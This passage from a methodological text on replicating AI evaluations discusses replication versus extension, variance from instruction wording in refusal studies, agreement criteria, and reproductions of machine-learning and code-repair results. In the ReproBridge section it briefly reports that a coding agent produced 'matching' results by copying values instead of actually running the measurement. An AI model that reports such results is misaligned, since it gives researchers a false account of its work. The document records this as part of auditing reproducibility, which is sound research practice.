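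But we can reach the same conclusion if we call the second study a successful extension, because that also means it supports a wider claim. The distinction between replication and extension matters more when the second study fails. If the caffeine experimenters had measured heartbeats correctly, their result would count against a general theory of expectations, but the finding about rats could still be sound. AI evaluators need to distinguish evidence against a general theory from evidence against the original finding, so Machery's distinction is useful to them even if he is wrong about how psychologists should use the word "replication".

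The same defenders also point out that populations are vague. Two laboratories never recruit from exactly the same population, so a strict reader of Machery might have to call every repeat an extension. This is less of a problem for instruction wordings, because a second team can draw from the same published list. It remains a problem for human uplift trials and tests by expert attackers, so their protocols should state the recruitment criteria that make two groups count as samples of one population.

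Fletcher and colleagues object that the account is too restrictive about what researchers may generalise from a replication and misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalisation. People do often generalise without a random sample. A chemist who measures the melting point of one bar of pure gold can apply the result to all gold, because she has good reason to think that the melting point doesn't vary between bars. Similarly, an evaluator doesn't need to send requests from a random sample of office locations.

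Nobody has a comparable reason yet for instruction wording. In the prompt studies described earlier, wording made little difference to one model's results but a great deal to those of another model of the same size. A team may generalise from wordings it chose by hand, but it should state why it expects other wordings to behave the same way. It could also choose wordings that differ as much as possible. If six very different instructions all produce about the same refusal rate, that is decent evidence that a seventh would too, although the team can't calculate a standard error for that prediction in the usual way.

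Alongi and colleagues keep Machery's distinction but make it a matter of degree. Studies are replications if they all have the same true effect, and they come closer to being extensions the more their true effects vary. Alongi and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain how much the true effects vary. Estimating that variation is worthwhile, but the estimate is a poor way to label a single second study. A large difference between the two results would make the second study look like an extension, so no study could count as a badly failed replication.

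### The verdict on the two refusal studies

In the example of the two refusal rates, suppose the second team tested the same dated model with the same filters and judge, and drew its requests from the stated pool. How we classify its study then depends on whether the first team had declared the wording random or held it constant.

With the invented variance components from the section on sampling, a study of 400 requests under one wording has a variance of 0.0019 if the claim covers all wordings and 0.0003 if it covers only that one. The variances of two independent studies add up, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0019}$, or 6.2 percentage points, for the broad claim and $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0003}$, or 2.4 points, for the narrow one. (The first calculation in this reference gave 2.7 points because it used each team's own refusal rate.)

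| Role of the wording in the first claim | What the second team ran | Standard error of the difference | The 8-point gap in standard errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Replication | 6.2 points | 1.3 | The studies are compatible |
| Held constant | Extension | 2.4 points | 3.3 | The original claim is still untested |

If the wording was random, a gap of 1.3 standard errors could easily arise by chance, so the two results are compatible. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 20 points, which is too wide for the second study to confirm the 86%. Both teams estimated the same average over wordings, and their combined best estimate is 82%, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

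This verdict relies on the assumption that refusal rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points and the gap would count as a failure to replicate. Neither team tested a second wording, so the assessor has to take the standard deviation from a pilot study or other published work. Estimating it from the gap itself would always make the gap look normal.

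If the first team held the wording constant, the second team ran an extension. An assessor who used the standard error of 2.4 points and found a gap 3.3 times as large might wrongly report a failed replication, even though the second team never tested the wording in the claim. The calculation does suggest that the model refuses less often under the second wording, by somewhere between 3 and 13 points, which would be useful to a developer writing a third wording.

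### Choosing a criterion for agreement

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose that a replication with language models should count as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the output isn't identical. Researchers still have to decide how similar the results must be. Alongi and colleagues cite a project that applied 13 measures of success to one set of replications in the social sciences. The success rate ranged from 28.6% by the strictest measure to 74.8% by the most lenient.

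Devezer and Buzbas, in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, compare two common rules for judging whether a replication succeeded. The first requires its effect to have the same direction as the original, and the second requires the new estimate to fall within a few standard errors of the old one. They expect more studies to pass the first. A third common rule requires both studies to be statistically significant, and it can give opposite verdicts on two nearly identical estimates if one falls just below the cutoff and the other just above.

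A margin in the units of the result, like Gringras's 2 points, is easier to defend. Suppose the team sets it at 5 percentage points before the second study. The results agree if they pass an equivalence test at that margin, and they disagree if the whole interval for the difference lies beyond 5 points on one side. Otherwise, the second study was too small to decide, and in the refusal example with a random wording it was much too small.

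A team can estimate the size of this problem in advance by calculating how often two studies of the same design would agree if the claim were true. The table shows the results for the refusal study, assuming normally distributed errors. Two studies count as agreeing if their observed rates differ by at most 5 points.

| Design of each study | What the claim leaves random | Standard error of the difference | Chance of agreement |
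|---|---|---|---|
| 400 requests, one wording | Requests and runs | 2.4 points | 96% |
| 400 requests, one wording | Requests, wordings and runs | 6.2 points | 58% |
| 400 requests spread over 16 wordings | Requests, wordings and runs | 2.8 points | 92% |
| 400 requests spread over 40 wordings | Requests, wordings and runs | 2.6 points | 94% |

If each team tests one wording, a true claim about wordings in general would seem to fail 42% of the time. Each of the four designs needs 400 model calls, so the teams can avoid most of these false alarms without extra testing.

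### How large a study has to be

Matteucci and Neumann use the same idea for results that aren't single numbers, such as rankings of models. They ask how likely two independent studies of the same size are to agree within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and they call a study externally valid if this probability is at least $\alpha$. (Here $\alpha$ is the desired chance of agreement, such as 0.95, and has nothing to do with a significance level.)

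Their method needs a similarity $k$ between any two results, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. To compare two studies, they take the average similarity of results within each study, add the two averages, and subtract twice the average similarity between the studies. This gives the square of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero if both studies found the same results in the same proportions.

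If each study draws $n$ levels of the random factor, and $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity of two independently drawn results, the squared discrepancy is on average

$$\frac{2(1 - \bar{k})}{n}.$$

A quantity that can't be negative exceeds 20 times its average at most one time in 20. By this rule, known as Markov's inequality, the chance that two studies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2(1-\bar{k})/(n\varepsilon^2)$. For a chance of agreement of at least $\alpha$, the smallest sufficient size $n^*$ therefore satisfies

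$$n^* \le \frac{2(1 - \bar{k})}{(1 - \alpha)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\bar{k} = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.2$, the bound is $0.2 / (0.05 \times 0.2) = 20$.

Suppose a team compares two models and records which one refuses more often under each wording. Two results have a similarity of 1 if the same model leads in both and 0 if not. A mean similarity of 0.9 means that two random wordings produce the same leader 90% of the time, which happens when one model leads under about 95% of wordings. Under the tolerance, the two studies can differ by up to 32 percentage points in the share of wordings under which a given model leads. So 20 wordings per study are certainly enough for this rather generous standard of agreement.

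Far fewer wordings would be enough. An exact calculation for this example gives a 97% chance of agreement with only four wordings in each study. Matteucci and Neumann call the bound "rather loose". They recommend a small preliminary study and a tighter estimate, based on their result that the discrepancy shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They tried this on existing data about ways to convert categories into numbers, adding ten datasets at a time. After 20 datasets, the estimated number of datasets needed was 13, so the procedure stopped. With 30 and 40 datasets, the estimate was 12, so stopping at 20 would have done no harm.

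Studies can be very likely to agree even when the evaluation is poor. In a large collection of language-model results, Matteucci and Neumann found cases where studies of any size would agree almost perfectly. They suggest this can happen when most models fail most subtasks, because the models are then tied whichever subtask the researcher draws. A refusal study in which every model refuses every request would replicate just as well, but we couldn't use it to tell which model is safer.

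### A shift in execution or chance

So far we have assumed that the second team did what it meant to do. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, write the result of a repeated experiment as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the result to expect from a faithful execution, $D$ is a systematic shift that comes from carrying out the experiment differently, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation with an average of zero (here it is not a tolerance). Repeating the experiment averages out $\varepsilon$ but leaves $D$ as it was. If the second refusal team had accidentally bypassed the provider's filters, a hundred more runs would have given it a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

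In one case, a study tested an image-recognition program on 10,000 images. The published code gave every image the same label without warning. An AI agent that used this code got an error measure of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. With corrected code, the agent got 2.288. Chance could not have explained the first result, but someone who saw only 8.898 and 2.303 might well have concluded that the original finding was false.

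Such shifts are common enough to matter. Wang and colleagues had four models, working as coding agents, try to reproduce 1,029 results from 36 machine-learning papers. The agents succeeded 76.4% of the time on average with the papers' original code, and 92.6% with repaired code, setup instructions and a guide. People had already reproduced all of these results, so most of the agents' failures with the original code came from the execution rather than the findings.

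To decide whether a number matches, Wang and colleagues use five reference runs by five people working separately. If the runs have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, a sixth faithful run should fall within

$$\bar{x} \pm 2.78\, s \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

about 95% of the time, which is roughly three standard deviations either side. (They widen the interval to 1% of the mean where it would otherwise be narrower.) Five repeats of the refusal study with the same requests and wording would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a sixth should land within 3.7 points of their mean. This interval is for reruns of the same materials. A team that redraws the wordings needs the wider errors calculated earlier.

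A matching number isn't enough to establish a replication. An automated auditor examined 869 matching results that Gemini 3.8 Flash had produced with the original code and rejected 173 because the model had not carried out the measurement properly, for example by copying a value instead. The auditor made some mistakes, but two people who checked a sample of 818 outcomes agreed with most of its rejections. An assessor should therefore ask for the logs and saved answers even when the results match.

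Because of problems like these, Devezer and Buzbas consider most results impossible to interpret when a replication departs from the original. Such a result could come from the effect under study, from flaws in either experiment, or from the differences between the two experiments. Their view may be fair for psychology, where a laboratory can rarely rerun the original conditions alongside the new ones. AI evaluators can often do so at little expense. The second refusal team, for example, could run four combinations with 400 calls each.

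| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | Checks the object and the execution | Isolates the wording |
| New requests | Isolates the requests | The second study as it was |

In the top left cell, the only difference from the first study is chance variation in the model's answers, so the result should be within about 3.4 points of 86%. If it is 78%, the wording is not the cause, and the team should look for a changed model, missing filters or an error in its code. If it is 86% and the result in the cell to the right is 78%, the new wording is the likely cause. The second team would need the original requests, which the first team has left with a government institute.

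### When the model is no longer available

The top left cell also needs the original model, which may no longer be available when someone tries to repeat the study. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated part of FeedbackEval, a study by Dai and colleagues of how well language models repair faulty Python programs. A model received a faulty program with one of four kinds of feedback: test results, compiler messages, comments in the style of a human reviewer, or just a request to fix it. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were testing was deprecated during the replication, and they had to finish its runs before the cutoff date.

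They managed this for the two models they chose from the original five. The table gives the percentage of programs each model repaired on the first attempt.

| Feedback | GPT-4o: original | GPT-4o: replication | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-style comments | 50.1 | 50.2 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Compiler messages | 55.6 | 54.1 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
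| Simple request | 58.2 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Test results | 61.7 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

No overall score moved by more than 3 points, and test results were the most helpful feedback for both models in both studies. The agreement is weaker on the 164 HumanEval tasks, which make up half of the data. There, GPT-4o's score with test results fell from 85.6% to 78.7%, and the simple request came out ahead by a single task. Lalonde and colleagues describe such deviations as within expected variability, but they give no margin for the replication. The replication is close enough for a reader who needs only the overall order of the feedback types, but not for one who needs the HumanEval score to within 5 points.

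The team reused the original tasks, faulty programs and feedback, and sampled only the model's answers again. The study is therefore a replication of a claim about these 394 tasks and provides little new evidence about other programs.

Lalonde and colleagues left out one of the original experiments, in which the model got several rounds of feedback on 100 randomly selected tasks. The list of tasks and the tests for them were not public, and the team worried that a new selection would add variance. But if the tasks were meant to represent a wider population, a replication should draw 100 new ones. The missing tests were the more serious obstacle, since writing new ones would have changed how success was measured.

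Once a provider has switched off a model, whether a claim can still be replicated depends on the model's role in it. If the claim is about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nobody can replicate it any more, though outsiders can still rescore any saved answers. A study of a later Claude model tests a different object. If the claim is that test results help language models more than other feedback does, the model is a random factor, and a replication can use a current model as a new draw.

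### Explaining a failure afterwards

Lalonde and colleagues also ran a new study in Java, where showing the model test results did not produce the most repairs. GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 of 50 programs with logical errors after a simple request and 41 after seeing test results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that Java's testing tool may give less helpful messages than Python's. This is only a hypothesis, because they had also changed the model and the way they created the errors, and they call the study an exploratory extension.

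Original teams often respond similarly to a failed replication, defending their result by pointing to a detail the second team changed. After the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, it reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats were statistically significant, compared with 97% of the originals. Critics answered that many repeats had departed too far from the original methods. This defence is sometimes right, as the mislabelled images show. But every second study differs from the first in some detail, so the defence is always available and someone has to decide when to accept it.

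The first team can clearly object that the second study changed a detail if they had listed that detail as fixed before the second study. The second study was then an extension, so there is no failed replication to explain. An objection is also fair if the first team can point to an error in execution, such as a bug or missing filters, that would have been an error whatever the result.

The difficult cases involve a detail that the first team had declared random or hadn't mentioned. Suppose the first refusal team had claimed that the model refuses about 86% of requests however a developer words the instruction. A large replication over many wordings then finds 78%, and the team replies that the new wordings were too casual. Anyone can test this explanation. If it is right, the refusal rate should return to about 86% with new formal wordings and stay low with new casual ones. The wordings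 must be new because the team blamed casual wording only after seeing which of the old wordings had lower refusal rates.

The original claim fails even if the prediction comes true, because the team has narrowed the population from all wordings to formal ones. If the team instead limits the claim to the exact wording it used, the 86% may be correct, but developers who write their own instructions can no longer rely on it. The failed replication is also evidence that wording matters, which the original claim denied.

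A team that narrows its claim several times, first to the wording it used, then to the kind of request and then to the month of testing, ends up with a claim that covers only its own study. So that readers can see how much the claim has narrowed, the team should publish each narrower version with a new date, beside the original claim and the result that prompted the change.

A second team can also choose its label to suit the result. If it changes the wording and the judge, gets 85% and calls its study a successful replication, it should ask whether it would still have counted the study as a replication if the result had been 70%.
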